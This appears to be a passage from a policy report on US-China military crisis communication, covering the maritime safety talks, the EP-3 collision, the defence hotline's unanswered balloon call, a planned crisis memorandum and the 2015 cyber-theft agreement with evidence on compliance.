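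The two sides' accounts of the same meetings differ. After a session in Honolulu in November 2025, the American account, DVIDS's *United States Indo-Pacific Command hosted representatives from the People's Liberation Army Navy* (2025), described talks between operators about reducing "unsafe and unprofessional encounters". The Chinese navy said it had also criticised American freedom-of-navigation operations, voyages and flights meant to challenge maritime claims that Washington considers excessive. After the next session, in May 2026, the Chinese navy said China opposed "close-in reconnaissance and harassment", according to Global Times' *Chinese, US militaries hold candid, constructive exchanges on air and maritime safety* (2026).

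Michael Chase, then the Pentagon official responsible for China, said in the Department of Defense's *ASD Ratner and DASD Chase Discussion on the CMPR at CSIS* (2024) that the talks let the United States point out cases in which Chinese behaviour had put American forces at risk. He said China could raise cases too, but doubted it would find comparable ones. Officers have found some common ground in reviewing individual encounters. In November 2025 they discussed "typical cases" so that crews could behave more professionally, according to The Straits Times' *US, China held maritime security talks in Hawaii, Chinese navy says*.

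In December 2020 the two sides could not agree on an agenda, and the Chinese delegation did not appear for a scheduled video meeting. Admiral Philip Davidson, then head of Indo-Pacific Command, called this another example of China failing to honour its agreements. The Chinese navy replied that the Americans had tried to impose topics it had not accepted. China's complaint has some basis in the 1998 text, which requires consensus on the agenda. That rule protects each side from having topics forced on it, but it also lets either side block a meeting by refusing to discuss what the other cares about most.

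### The collision of April 2001

On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with a US Navy EP-3 surveillance aircraft about 110 kilometres from the Chinese island of Hainan. The fighter pilot, Wang Wei, died. The American pilot landed his damaged aircraft without clearance at a military airfield on Hainan, and the Chinese authorities held the crew of 24 for 11 days. Each government blamed the other's pilot. The United States had protested to China about close intercepts in December 2000.

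The maritime agreement was then three years old. It allowed for a special meeting if both sides wanted one, and both promised to keep the discussion confidential. It did not cover whom to call right after an incident, what a crew in distress may do, or who keeps an aircraft that lands in the other country's territory. The two governments were also arguing less about flying than about demands that no committee of naval officers could have granted. China wanted an apology and an end to the flights, and the United States wanted its crew and aircraft back.

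Diplomats settled the matter instead. Joseph Prueher, the American ambassador and a retired admiral, negotiated a letter with the Chinese foreign ministry and delivered it on 11 April. In it, the United States said it was "very sorry" for the loss of the pilot and for the EP-3 entering Chinese airspace and landing without verbal clearance, but did not apologise for the surveillance flight or accept blame for the collision. Chinese officials presented the letter as an apology, while American officials said it was not one. The wording fell within both win-sets because each government could describe it differently at home.

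The crew left the next day. In the letter, the United States also agreed to meet on 18 April to discuss the causes of the accident and ways to prevent another, and acknowledged that China intended to raise American reconnaissance at the meeting. American negotiators had let China raise the subject without accepting that reconnaissance was a problem to solve. Reconnaissance flights resumed in May. A chartered Russian cargo plane carried the disassembled EP-3 home in July.

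The two militaries held a special meeting under the maritime agreement in Guam in September 2001, more than five months after the collision. The agreement had little to do with ending the crisis, but it gave officers a forum to review the accident afterward.

### The 2014 memoranda and the aircraft annex

In August 2014 a Chinese fighter intercepted a US Navy P-8 submarine-hunting aircraft over the South China Sea. American officials called the manoeuvre "dangerous, unsafe and unprofessional", according to The Diplomat's *The US-China MOU on Air and Maritime Encounters* (2014). The National Interest's *MOUs* reports that the incident pushed Washington to seek results before the summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Beijing that November. Two working groups from each military held five week-long meetings over eight weeks, according to *When Eagle Meets Dragon*. The defence ministers signed two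 memoranda of understanding, and Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced them on 12 November.

The notification memorandum set up a way for the two militaries to tell each other about their major activities. Its annexes covered announcements of defence policy and strategy and the observation of exercises. Each government chose what to report, so neither had to reveal anything about its forces it preferred to hide.

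The encounter memorandum set out rules of behaviour that drew heavily on existing international rules for ships. At first it covered only encounters between ships, despite having "air" in its title. The ministries added an annex for aircraft in September 2015, in the Department of Defense's *Rules of Behavior for Safety of Air and Maritime Encounters (Supplement)* (2015), shortly before Xi's state visit to the United States. Under the annex, pilots should keep a secure distance, communicate clearly and avoid "uncivil language or unfriendly physical gestures". The Himalayan Times' *China, US stress good manners in avoiding aerial incidents* quoted that clause and added that there was no evidence of insults playing a part in any recent encounter.

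The 1998 agreement is worded as a legal commitment, with "Parties" who "shall" do things and a date on which it enters into force, but it requires little more than meetings. The encounter memorandum describes how the two militaries should behave, in softer language. It refers to "Sides", and its annex describes what aircrew "should" do. The Congressional Research Service's *President Obama's November 2014 Visit to China* calls both 2014 memoranda non-binding.

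Voluntary wording suited both governments. The Obama administration needed no Senate vote and could keep flying its surveillance missions. The rules for encounters also promoted standards that the United States already wanted China to follow. China could treat the memoranda as its own leader's idea, because Xi had suggested such measures to Obama at their summit in California in June 2013. The text, the Department of Defense's *Rules of Behavior for Safety of Air and Maritime Encounters* (2014), begins by honouring the two presidents' discussion there, so Chinese officials could see that their leader had approved.

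The text next recognises that China is a party to the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, and that the United States, which has never ratified it, observes customary international law. This wording describes each country's position accurately without requiring either to accept the other's reading of what the law permits.

China also gained status. Zhou (2015), in *A Good Beginning, But Only Halfway Done*, noted that the PLA lagged well behind the American military but that the memorandum somehow treated the two as equals. Zhou Bo, a fellow of the PLA's Academy of Military Science, called the agreement the first confidence-building measure the two militaries had concluded. Such measures make intentions easier to read without limiting forces. The Diplomat welcomed the rules as a step forward but doubted that they would prevent some future incidents, because they did not address the basic disagreement.

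### Counting risky intercepts

On 17 October 2023 the Pentagon released photographs and videos of Chinese fighters flying close to American aircraft. It said it had recorded more than 180 "coercive and risky" intercepts since the autumn of 2021, more than in the whole previous decade. The U.S. Air Force's *U.S. Focuses on Deterrence as China Raises Stakes in Indo-Pacific* reports about 100 further cases involving allies and partners over the same two years. In one video from 2023, according to the 315th Airlift Wing, a Chinese fighter sped alongside an American aircraft and cut in front of it, and the turbulence visibly shook the crew. Soon after the Pentagon's release, Pacific Air Forces' *Unprofessional Intercept of US B-52 over South China Sea* publicised the interception of a bomber at night in poor visibility.

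Outsiders would find the count hard to check, because it came from information that the Pentagon had only just declassified, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, and because it depends on American officials' judgement of which intercepts were risky. The Pentagon also did not give the total number of intercepts. General Kenneth Wilsbach, the commander of Pacific Air Forces, said in September 2023 that it was not uncommon for Chinese aircraft to intercept American ones ten times a day, and that most of these intercepts were safe, according to The Washington Times (2023). If ten a day were the average, which is more than Wilsbach claimed, there would have been about 7,300 intercepts in two years, and about one in forty would have been risky. Without yearly totals, nobody can tell whether Chinese pilots became more reckless or simply met American aircraft more often. A comparison with the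 previous decade could mislead for the same reason.

The Chinese government does not appear to publish comparable data on unsafe encounters. A research group in Beijing, the South China Sea Strategic Situation Probing Initiative, estimates how many reconnaissance flights the United States makes near China. Its figures cannot be compared with the Pentagon's, because the Pentagon counts bad behaviour during encounters and the Chinese group counts the flights that lead to them.

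China's replies to the Pentagon have also been about the missions. BNN Bloomberg (2023) reported that Liu Pengyu, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington, told the United States to stop spreading disinformation and other countries to "stop undermining China's national security". When the Pentagon published its next annual report on the Chinese military in December 2024, China's defence ministry said that the report exaggerated the threat from China and that the United States should reflect on its own risky approach, Hayley Wong reported in the *South China Morning Post*.

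By then American officials were saying that Chinese behaviour had improved. Bloomberg's *US Says China Curbs 'Dangerous' Military Acts After Xi Met Biden* (2023) reported that Admiral John Aquilino, the head of Indo-Pacific Command, told reporters in December 2023 that he had seen no dangerous acts since Xi met President Joe Biden in California the month before. A year later the Department of Defense said that risky intercepts of American aircraft had fallen since late 2023, though Chinese forces continued to manoeuvre unsafely near American allies. Ely Ratner, then the Pentagon's senior official for the region, called the decline "substantial". None of them gave a number, so the 180 can't be compared with a later figure.

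### Suspensions and resumptions

The talks have stopped more than once. Washington cut back military contacts after the 2001 collision, and Beijing froze them after American arms sales to Taiwan in 2008 and 2010. The longest recent gap began in August 2022, when China suspended several channels, including this one, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. The previous maritime meeting had been in December 2021, according to The Washington Times (2024). Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to resume the talks, and the full annual meeting returned a year later in Qingdao, according to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2024). The most recent one took place in Shanghai in November 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) and Arab News' *China, US hold annual maritime military safety talks in Shanghai* (2026).

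| Date | What happened | Account |
|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | Last meeting before the suspension | The Washington Times |
| August 2022 | China suspends the talks | The Washington Times |
| November 2023 | Biden and Xi agree to resume them | The Washington Times |
| 3–4 April 2024 | Working group, Honolulu | CNN |
| 6–8 November 2024 | Working group and annual meeting, Qingdao | U.S. Indo-Pacific Command |
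| April 2025 | First talks of Trump's second term | The Straits Times |
| 18–20 November 2025 | Working group and annual meeting, Honolulu | DVIDS |
| 28–29 May 2026 | Working group, Honolulu | Global Times |
| 18–20 November 2026 | Working group and annual meeting, Shanghai | Global Times |

Since 2024 the meetings have gone ahead even when other contacts failed. China hosted the Americans in Qingdao in the same month that its defence minister refused to meet the US defence secretary. The two militaries also met in 2025, a year of trade disputes. Chase said that China cancelled working-level talks less often than meetings between senior leaders. Few people notice when a working group fails to meet, so cancelling one sends a weaker signal than a minister's refusal, which makes news. But in 2022 China cut the working-level talks too, to show how strongly it objected to Pelosi's visit.

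The Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025) concludes that China uses military talks to punish or reward the United States instead of valuing them for their own sake. It also says that Beijing finds working-level contact useful for gauging American intentions. The two claims are compatible, since cancelling a meeting would hardly be a punishment if neither side benefited from it.

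### Whether the meetings have been worth holding

The dates make it hard to credit the meetings with any change in pilots' behaviour. The surge the Pentagon counted began in autumn 2021, before China suspended the talks, and had eased by December 2023, four months before they resumed. An American official previewing the April 2024 session said that unsafe behaviour had already been falling for several months, according to the Air Force Safety Center's *U.S., Chinese military officials resume talks on operational safety*.

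The improvement followed a meeting between the two presidents, and Ratner attributed it to senior-level diplomacy and the Pentagon's decision to publicise the intercepts. He had earlier called the intercepts part of a "centralized and concerted campaign" to make the United States and its allies change their lawful operations. China rejects that description, but the speed of the change suggests that somebody senior gave an instruction. If so, the encounter rules addressed the wrong problem, because they can help a pilot who misjudges a distance or loses his temper, but not one whose commanders want him to fly close.

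The 2014 rules might have helped keep the number of risky intercepts low before 2021, and avoided collisions leave no record. But the Pentagon has not published yearly figures for that decade, so nobody can compare the years before and after the memoranda. The meetings have not given China what it wanted either, as its navy was still complaining about American reconnaissance in 2026, 25 years after the EP-3 came down on Hainan.

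The meetings' survival is still a small success. When Biden and Xi decided to resume military contact, their officers already had a signed agreement, a familiar format and a set of rules to review, and they met again within five months. The nuclear laboratories never resumed their earlier exchange, because the two governments could not agree on a statement about it. The maritime talks restarted without such a statement. They also require little of either government, which helps explain why both keep attending and why so little seems to change.

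Better evidence would require the two sides to agree on what counts as a dangerous intercept, and each to report its yearly count along with the total number of encounters. The annual meeting would be a natural place for this work, since officers there already review how both militaries have applied the encounter rules. But under the 1998 agreement, the details of their discussions are confidential except for what both sides agree to release.

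## The defence hotline and calls that went unanswered

The two defence ministries have a secure telephone line, the Defense Telephone Link, for matters that cannot wait for the next scheduled maritime talks. On 4 February 2023, just after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, US defence secretary Lloyd Austin asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, who declined. Chinese officers have taken other difficult calls, although American officials often cite this refusal as evidence that China will not talk in a crisis. Anyone designing a new line should therefore ask which calls China accepts and why.

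### How the Defense Telephone Link works

Robert Gates, then US defence secretary, agreed on the hotline with Chinese leaders in Beijing in November 2007. Officials signed the agreement in Shanghai on 29 February 2008, and Gates made the first call that April. The hotline connects the Pentagon with China's Ministry of National Defence. It is mainly for the defence secretary and the defence minister, and pilots and ships' captains cannot use it.

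Hotline calls between the defence ministers have to be arranged. Staff on one side request a call, and staff on the other find out whether and when their minister will take it. Secure calls between the top uniformed officers must also be arranged. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the Senate that the Chinese side had asked on 31 December 2020 for a call with him. He spoke to General Li Zuocheng, his Chinese counterpart, on 8 January 2021.

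An American defence secretary can accept a call himself, though in a crisis he would first consult the White House. China's defence minister has less freedom. He represents the PLA to foreigners but does not command it, and the office that handles his foreign contacts belongs to the Central Military Commission. He would presumably need the Commission's approval, and probably Xi's, to discuss a crisis. In 2021 Austin's staff reportedly tried to arrange a call with one of the Commission's vice-chairmen instead, but China regarded Wei as the proper counterpart. By February 2023 Wei had even less authority, because he had lost his seat on the Commission the previous October and was about to retire.

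### The Washington-Moscow line

The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had brought them close to nuclear war, according to The Watch, an American military magazine. During the crisis, a long message between the leaders could take half a day to arrive and be decoded.

The US-Soviet hotline carried text by teleprinter and was not the red telephone of popular imagination. Each government wrote in its own language. The 1963 memorandum required both governments to keep the link running and to deliver any message promptly to their head of government. Operators at each end sent test messages around the clock, often passages from literature. When war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours in June 1967, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, used the line to write to President Lyndon Johnson, and the two exchanged about twenty messages.

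Kosygin could send a message without Johnson's consent, whereas the Defense Telephone Link requires two people to agree to speak at the same time. Text also gave the Soviet leadership time to discuss a reply, which would suit a Chinese system in which a minister waits for instructions. On a voice call, he has to respond immediately, through an interpreter, to something his superiors may not have discussed.

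The design is only part of the explanation. Moscow and Washington both feared a nuclear war that could begin within minutes, so each had a strong reason to read the other's messages. China and the United States have had a telephone line between their presidents since 1998, but it did not get them talking quickly after American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade the following year.

### The balloon, February 2023

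The public record gives exact times for only part of the episode.

| Washington time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 28 January | The balloon enters American airspace over Alaska |
| 1 February, evening | The State Department protests to a senior Chinese diplomat in Washington |
| 2 February | The Pentagon announces that it is tracking the balloon |
| 3 February | China's foreign ministry expresses regret and calls it a civilian weather airship blown off course. Secretary of State Antony Blinken postpones a trip to Beijing and speaks by telephone with Wang Yi, China's senior diplomat |
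| 4 February, 2:39 pm | An F-22 fighter shoots the balloon down off South Carolina. In Beijing it is 3:39 am on Sunday |
| 4 February, immediately afterwards | The Pentagon requests a secure call between Austin and Wei |
| 5 February | China's foreign and defence ministries protest |
| 7 February | The Pentagon discloses that China has declined the call |
| 9 February | China's defence ministry explains its refusal |

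The Pentagon said it had asked for the call because open lines of communication mattered most at such moments. Tan Kefei, the Chinese defence ministry's spokesman, replied that the United States had attacked a civilian airship, in breach of international practice. He said the attack had not created a proper atmosphere for the two militaries to talk.

President Biden had told the military on 1 February to shoot the balloon down once it could do so safely. Washington could have asked Wei for a call in the three days before it fired, but asked only afterwards. By then Wei had little to gain from one. Austin would presumably have asked what the balloon was carrying. Wei would have contradicted China's foreign ministry by admitting to surveillance, and would have convinced nobody by repeating the weather story. He could also have used the call to protest, but his ministry could do that in public.

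China did not go completely silent, since Wang had spoken to Blinken the day before. What it refused was contact between the militaries.

### The suspension of 2022 and the return in 2023

The two militaries already had little contact when the balloon appeared. On 5 August 2022, two days after Pelosi left Taiwan, China's foreign ministry announced eight countermeasures. Three cancelled military channels: the annual defence policy talks, the maritime safety meetings, and calls between theatre commanders, who run each side's operations in a region. The other five suspended civilian cooperation in areas such as climate and drug control.

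The telephone link was not on that list. During the August 2022 crisis, according to press reports at the time, senior Chinese officers did not return calls from Austin and Milley. The White House said that some channels between military leaders remained open, and Austin met Wei in Cambodia in November 2022. The link still existed in February 2023, and the Pentagon still knew how to request a call. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, which relays reporting from Hong Kong, therefore oversimplifies when it says that Beijing suspended the hotline in August 2022.

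The November 2023 agreement between Biden and Xi covered all three cancelled channels and senior military contact. The top uniformed officers spoke five weeks later. The defence ministers spoke in April 2024, after China had replaced its minister, and theatre commanders held a call that September. UA.News describes use of the restored hotline as limited. In November 2024 the new Chinese minister, Dong Jun, declined to meet Austin in Laos, and his ministry blamed American arms sales to Taiwan. Robertson (2024), in *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks*, describes this as the first such breakdown in a year.

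### Why a call goes unanswered

One explanation is that no officer may speak until the leadership has decided what to say. China's response to the embassy bombing of May 1999 fits this well. Jiang Zemin did not speak to President Bill Clinton for about six days, while the leadership settled China's policy in the enlarged Standing Committee meetings described earlier. Clinton had also apologised in public by then, so the delay may have been partly a punishment. After the EP-3 collision in 2001, the American ambassador likewise struggled for hours to reach anyone in Beijing who had something to tell him.

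China's defence ministry describes how it makes decisions in similar terms. In October 2026 its spokesman Chen Xi said that diplomacy between the two presidents sets the direction for military relations, according to Xinhua's *国防部：愿同美方一道落实好两国元首重要共识* (2026). This is standard official language, but it matches the order in which contacts resumed in 2023.

Chinese officials may also have lacked the authority to answer in the first hours of the balloon episode, when it was before dawn on a Sunday in Beijing. That explains the following days less well, because China had a public position by then and its defence ministry presented the refusal as a considered decision.

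Another explanation is that Chinese officials think a crisis line rewards risky American conduct, but this better explains why China was slow to build crisis mechanisms than why it refuses a particular call. American officials say their Chinese counterparts have compared such arrangements to a seat belt that encourages a driver to speed. If this worry were the main reason for silence, China should avoid talking about encounters even when relations are good. Yet after the maritime talks of May 2026, the Chinese military complained about American reconnaissance but also said that communication helps front-line troops behave more professionally, according to Anadolu's *Chinese, US militaries hold talks to 'avoid miscalculation'* (2026). The worry might apply in a narrower form to the balloon case, if Beijing feared that taking the call would make the shooting look like an acceptable way to handle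 a stray airship.

Withholding contact can also be a way to show anger, but the refusal has to be visible. A government that lacks authority to answer has good reason to hide that. China published its cancellations in August 2022 and tied them to Pelosi's visit. It also named a grievance when Dong declined to meet Austin in 2024. Tan's statement about the balloon follows the same pattern, so a signal is probably the best single explanation for that refusal too, though "atmosphere" would have been an equally convenient excuse for a ministry that had no answer ready. Biden later said that Xi had not known where the balloon was, but China rejected his remarks.

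The calls China did accept help to explain why it left others unanswered. Burdette and colleagues recall that in October 2020 Chinese officials feared an American attack. The two militaries' new crisis communications working group met late that month, and Milley called Li Zuocheng on 30 October to say that no attack was coming. Li took the call even though relations were very bad. It gave him information he badly wanted and did not require him to explain anything. In Austin's 2023 call, China would have had to do the explaining and the United States would have received the information.

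### The working group and the unsigned memorandum

The working group's October 2020 meeting included people close to military operations. South China Morning Post's *Days before American poll, China and US militaries talk crisis prevention* lists representatives of the American Joint Staff and Indo-Pacific Command. The Chinese participants came from the Central Military Commission's international office, its Joint Staff Department and the Southern Theatre Command, which covers the South China Sea. Both sides agreed that the two militaries needed ways to communicate quickly during a crisis and to review events afterwards.

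The group met again in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026. China's defence ministry called this the group's fourth meeting, according to Xinhua's *【双语】国防部：中美两国防务部门就各层级交流对话保持沟通协调* (2026). UA.News calls it the first, but the group had already met in 2020. It was the first meeting since Xi's state visit in September. Cynthia Carras, the Pentagon's principal director for China, Taiwan and Mongolia, represented the United States. Senior Colonel Wang Wei, deputy head of the bureau for the Americas and Oceania in the PLA's international office, represented China. The Pentagon said the two sides had discussed additional channels for crises but gave no details of any agreement.

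The meeting was part of a wider revival of military contacts. US defence secretary Pete Hegseth and Dong had agreed in Malaysia in autumn 2025 to set up channels "to deconflict and de-escalate any problems that arise", as The Watch quotes Hegseth. That December, American officials told a visiting Chinese general that they wanted a wider range of military contacts, according to the *Readout of December 2025 U.S.-China Defense Policy Coordination Talks* from the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. At the end of August 2026, Admiral Samuel Paparo, head of Indo-Pacific Command, met General Yang Zhibin in Canada. Yang runs the Eastern Theatre Command, which faces Taiwan, and theatre commanders had not spoken for two years. In June, NCAFP's *US China Report 2026*, from an American foreign policy committee, had judged the existing crisis mechanisms insufficient.

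On 26 September, after Xi's visit to Washington, China announced that the two militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The White House left this promise out of its own list of results. The Taiwanese news outlet UDN reported in *中美兩軍擬簽危機溝通備忘錄 北京稱將「盡快」完成* that the Pentagon had not confirmed it by the next day.

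China also did not say in its announcement whether the memorandum would create a new hotline, how officials should use the existing ones, or which events would trigger a consultation. Unnamed sources described a plan for contact at three levels: presidents, ministers and front-line commanders. World Journal's *北京稱中美將簽軍事備忘錄 沒說是否建立新熱線 華府未證實* reports that a direct link between Indo-Pacific Command and the Eastern Theatre Command was the most important part.

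By mid-November the delay appeared to be in Washington. Three unnamed sources told the South China Morning Post that the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department differed over what the memorandum should cover. One of them said Beijing seemed ready to conclude it, while American officials disagreed about how far to take cooperation. UDN's *防台海擦槍走火？美中研擬軍事危機協議 傳1原因進展緩慢* and Interfax's *КНР и США разрабатывают соглашение для предотвращения инцидентов между военными* both relay the newspaper's account, so this is a single report, and it doesn't establish what each department wanted. The latest account, published on 3 December in The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026), repeats that progress has been slow and reports no signature.

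If the report is right, the two sides have swapped their usual roles. China's leader had publicly endorsed better crisis communication, which gave his ministry permission to proceed, while the American side had not settled who had the authority to agree.

### What gets a line used

An unnamed Chinese analyst told the South China Morning Post that the working group is too junior, and that existing mechanisms can handle a close encounter between aircraft but not a crisis over Taiwan or one involving nuclear weapons, as UDN relays. A line between more senior people could help, but a government may make a point by refusing their calls, as Austin found. Junior staff can say little without approval from above.

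Routine messages help with part of this problem. In 1988, Washington and Moscow opened nuclear risk reduction centres, staffed day and night, to exchange standard notices about missile launches and other activities. They sent each other more than 25,000 notifications under the New START arms treaty alone. When Russia suspended that treaty in February 2023, it said it would keep giving notice of missile launches under an older agreement. Because the centres were in constant use, trained staff were always at both ends, and a message did not itself suggest alarm.

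Routine meetings, such as the maritime talks that China cancelled in 2022, are easier to stop than routine messages. A meeting needs travel, a host and usually a public statement, so a government can easily protest by cancelling it. The government has much less to withhold when the exchange is a one-line notice about a satellite or a missile test.

The two countries' space agencies offer a small example of technical communication. For years, when two of their satellites might collide, NASA wrote to its Chinese counterpart, asking it not to manoeuvre its satellite while NASA moved its own. In October 2025 Alvin Drew, a NASA official, said that the Chinese agency had sent such a message for the first time, offering to move its own satellite. Both sides wanted to keep their satellites, the message revealed little beyond an orbit, and neither had to accept blame. A collision between military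 aircraft would offer none of those advantages, so the example supports starting with narrow technical notices rather than expecting this habit to carry over to a crisis.

Pre-agreed first messages address the lack of authority most directly. The two leaderships could approve a short text in advance that a duty officer could send without asking anyone. It might confirm that a warning had arrived, name the person handling it, and give a time for the next message. It would contain no explanation or apology. Sending it would be much safer for the officer than using his own judgement, because he would be following an instruction from above.

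Such a message would not stop a leadership that wanted to punish the other side with silence. The 1963 memorandum suggests a partial answer, because it required each side to pass on the messages it received, whether or not anyone replied. Under a similar rule, Austin could have sent Wei a written account of the shooting, and Wei's superiors could have read it even if he refused to talk. In the AI incident channel, too, both governments would find it easier to keep a duty to receive and pass on warnings than a duty to talk.

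## The 2015 agreement on commercial cyber theft

On 25 September 2015, during Xi's first state visit to Washington, the two governments promised to stop a kind of spying that neither admitted to. According to the White House's *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015), neither government "will conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets, "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". Unlike the rules for ships and aircraft, which cover behaviour that both crews can see, this promise covered conduct that governments hide.

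The promise is also narrow. It applies only to theft over computer networks, so it does not cover a bribed engineer who leaves with a memory stick. A government breaks it only if it carries out or knowingly supports the theft in order to help a company compete.

### Commercial and security espionage

The promise did not cover most spying. Without breaking it, either government could still hack the other's ministries, or a private arms maker, to learn about weapons. In the summer of 2015 the US government disclosed that intruders had taken records on more than 21 million people from its personnel office. American officials suspected China, but James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, said the United States would not have hesitated given the same chance. American officials objected much more to a Chinese spy stealing a turbine design and passing it to a Chinese turbine maker.

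Washington drew the line at spying for commercial gain, which suited American interests. In *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015), Obama said that the US government does not spy online for commercial gain. It would have little use for such spying, because an agency that stole a design would have to choose which of several competing American companies to give it to. American companies also owned much of the technology worth stealing, and the line left US intelligence agencies free to continue their existing work.

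The line is harder to draw in China's system, where the state owns many of the largest companies and plans whole industries, and a stolen engine design may help the same manufacturer supply both airlines and the air force. China could also answer American complaints by pointing to American spying on Chinese companies. According to press reports in 2014, documents leaked by the former intelligence contractor Edward Snowden showed that the US National Security Agency had broken into the servers of Huawei, a Chinese telecoms company. American officials said such operations served security and not American business, but Chinese officials had no way to check this.

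### Why Beijing accepted

The United States put pressure on China for sixteen months before the agreement. In May 2014 the Justice Department indicted five PLA officers, the first time it had charged foreign government personnel with commercial cyber espionage. China responded by suspending a bilateral working group on cyber issues. In April 2015 Obama signed an order allowing sanctions on people and companies involved in serious cyber attacks or theft, and by the end of August newspapers were reporting that the United States was preparing sanctions against Chinese companies. On 16 September he called the alleged theft "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*.

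The state visit gave the threat of sanctions a deadline. Sanctions announced just before it, or while Xi was in the country, would have embarrassed him at home and abroad. Earlier that month Xi had sent Meng Jianzhu, the Party's top official for law enforcement and security, to Washington to negotiate. Obama kept the threat in place even after getting the promise, warning of sanctions at the same appearance where he announced the "common understanding" (Spetalnick and Martina, 2015, *Obama announces 'understanding' with China's Xi on cyber theft but remains wary*).

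Pressure alone might have produced a refusal, because a leader who gives in to a public threat looks weak. The wording made acceptance easier because it described what "neither country's government" would do, so Xi could present it as a rule for both. USITO's *State Visit Outcomes Include US-China Cyber Space Cooperation* quotes another text from the visit, under which states and companies should not illegally use technology and commercial advantages for gain. Chinese officials could apply that to American technology companies.

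China did not have to admit anything either. Xi told reporters that China opposed and fought the theft of commercial secrets, and invited the United States to raise its concerns through existing channels. He left out the clause about intent when he described the promise, at least in the interpreter's version. He had told Obama that he could not guarantee the behaviour of 1.3 billion people. Obama agreed that this was reasonable, and the word "knowingly" in the agreement allowed for it.

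Xi had domestic reasons to rein in Chinese hackers. *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by the American security company FireEye, describes his campaign against officials and officers who used state resources for private ends, and his reorganisation of the military, which brought scattered cyber units under central control. An army hacker who stole designs for a company on the side was a problem for both efforts. Putnam found a similar pattern at the Bonn summit, where foreign demands helped people who already wanted the same policy at home. No Chinese document confirms that Xi agreed for these reasons, and the reforms would probably have gone ahead without the promise.

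### Requests, ministers and a hotline

The two governments also agreed to help each other investigate cybercrime. If an American company finds an intruder working through a server in China, the FBI can send the Chinese police the technical traces and ask them to investigate or collect evidence. China should answer promptly, cooperate as far as its laws allow, and report the results. Ministers review how quickly and how well each side has answered, and officials can use a hotline if a request stalls.

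This procedure suits cases in which the intruder is a criminal whom both governments want to stop, but it is a poor way to investigate a government. China's Ministry of State Security, its main civilian intelligence agency, took part in the dialogue. If one of the ministry's own hackers was responsible for an intrusion, an American request could show the ministry which traces he had left. The U.S. Department of Justice's *First U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2015) does not list the PLA, whose officers the United States had indicted, among the Chinese participants.

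In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Statement*, the American ministers described the dialogue as a way to ensure that both sides upheld their commitments. But the published summaries of the dialogue's meetings include no procedure for deciding whether a government had broken the promise about theft. The ministers were reviewing how well the police forces cooperated, which they could discuss without accusing each other.

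The dialogue produced results, though slowly. At the first meeting, in December 2015, ministers agreed on what a request should contain and how soon the other side should respond. Officials held a joint exercise in April 2016. In June, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Second U.S.-China Cybercrime and Related Issues High Level Joint Dialogue* (2016), the two sides settled how the hotline would work, decided to share samples of malicious software, and promised to give priority to cases of commercial theft. They announced the hotline's launch that December, more than fourteen months after the presidents agreed to it and about six weeks before Obama left office. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Third U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2016) also records a recommendation to meet once a year instead of twice, as originally agreed.

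The arrangement survived the change of president, unlike the AI channel of 2024. In October 2017 Trump's attorney general and acting homeland security secretary met Guo Shengkun, who had led the Chinese side at all three earlier meetings. The U.S. Department of Justice's *First U.S.-China Law Enforcement and Cybersecurity Dialogue* (2017) shows that both governments reaffirmed the 2015 promise and kept the hotline. The talks now covered drugs, deportations and fugitives as well as cybercrime, which probably helped the arrangement survive, because police and prosecutors in both countries had cases they wanted to pursue. The two governments hoped to meet again in 2018, but do not seem to have done so.

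### What FireEye counted

The best-known evidence on compliance comes from a June 2016 study by FireEye, whose analysts reviewed 72 groups they believed were based in China or worked in its interests. They identified 262 successful break-ins by these groups between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 at American organisations and 80 elsewhere. More than 70 of these break-ins were active in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016).

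Many people took this as a sign that the agreement was working. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) cited American security executives and government advisers in reporting that China appeared to be keeping its promise. FireEye was more cautious, noting that the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise. Its analysts also saw a further drop just before Xi's visit, which they thought Chinese officials might have arranged to avoid bad publicity.

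FireEye could count only the break-ins it detected through its own products and investigations, mostly for its customers, and its coverage varied by region. A hacker who became better at hiding would disappear from the data. The monthly totals count break-ins active that month, so a long one presumably appears in several months.

A more basic difficulty is that FireEye's total includes break-ins that did not violate the agreement. It counts intrusions at public bodies as well as companies, whatever the hackers wanted. If Chinese spies had cut back on military targets but stolen just as many trade secrets, the total would still have fallen.

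FireEye's list of corporate victims from late 2015 to mid-2016 has ten entries, including a healthcare organisation, an aerospace company and four semiconductor firms. At one American technology company, hackers gathered data on navigation software and seemed to be preparing to remove it. FireEye did not report seeing trade secrets leave any of the ten victims' networks after the agreement. That might mean that China was complying, that the hackers had not finished, or that they had hidden the evidence.

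### Indictments, tariffs and denials

American prosecutors later alleged that theft had continued. Kelli Vanderlee, an analyst at Mandiant, which had been part of FireEye in 2016, summarised the cases for a congressional commission in *China's Capabilities for State-Sponsored Cyber Espionage* (2022). In one indictment, unsealed in 2021, prosecutors accused hackers working for the Hainan branch of the Ministry of State Security of stealing commercial secrets in October 2015, a month after the promise. If that is true, at least one part of the Chinese state either had not received an order to stop or had ignored it.

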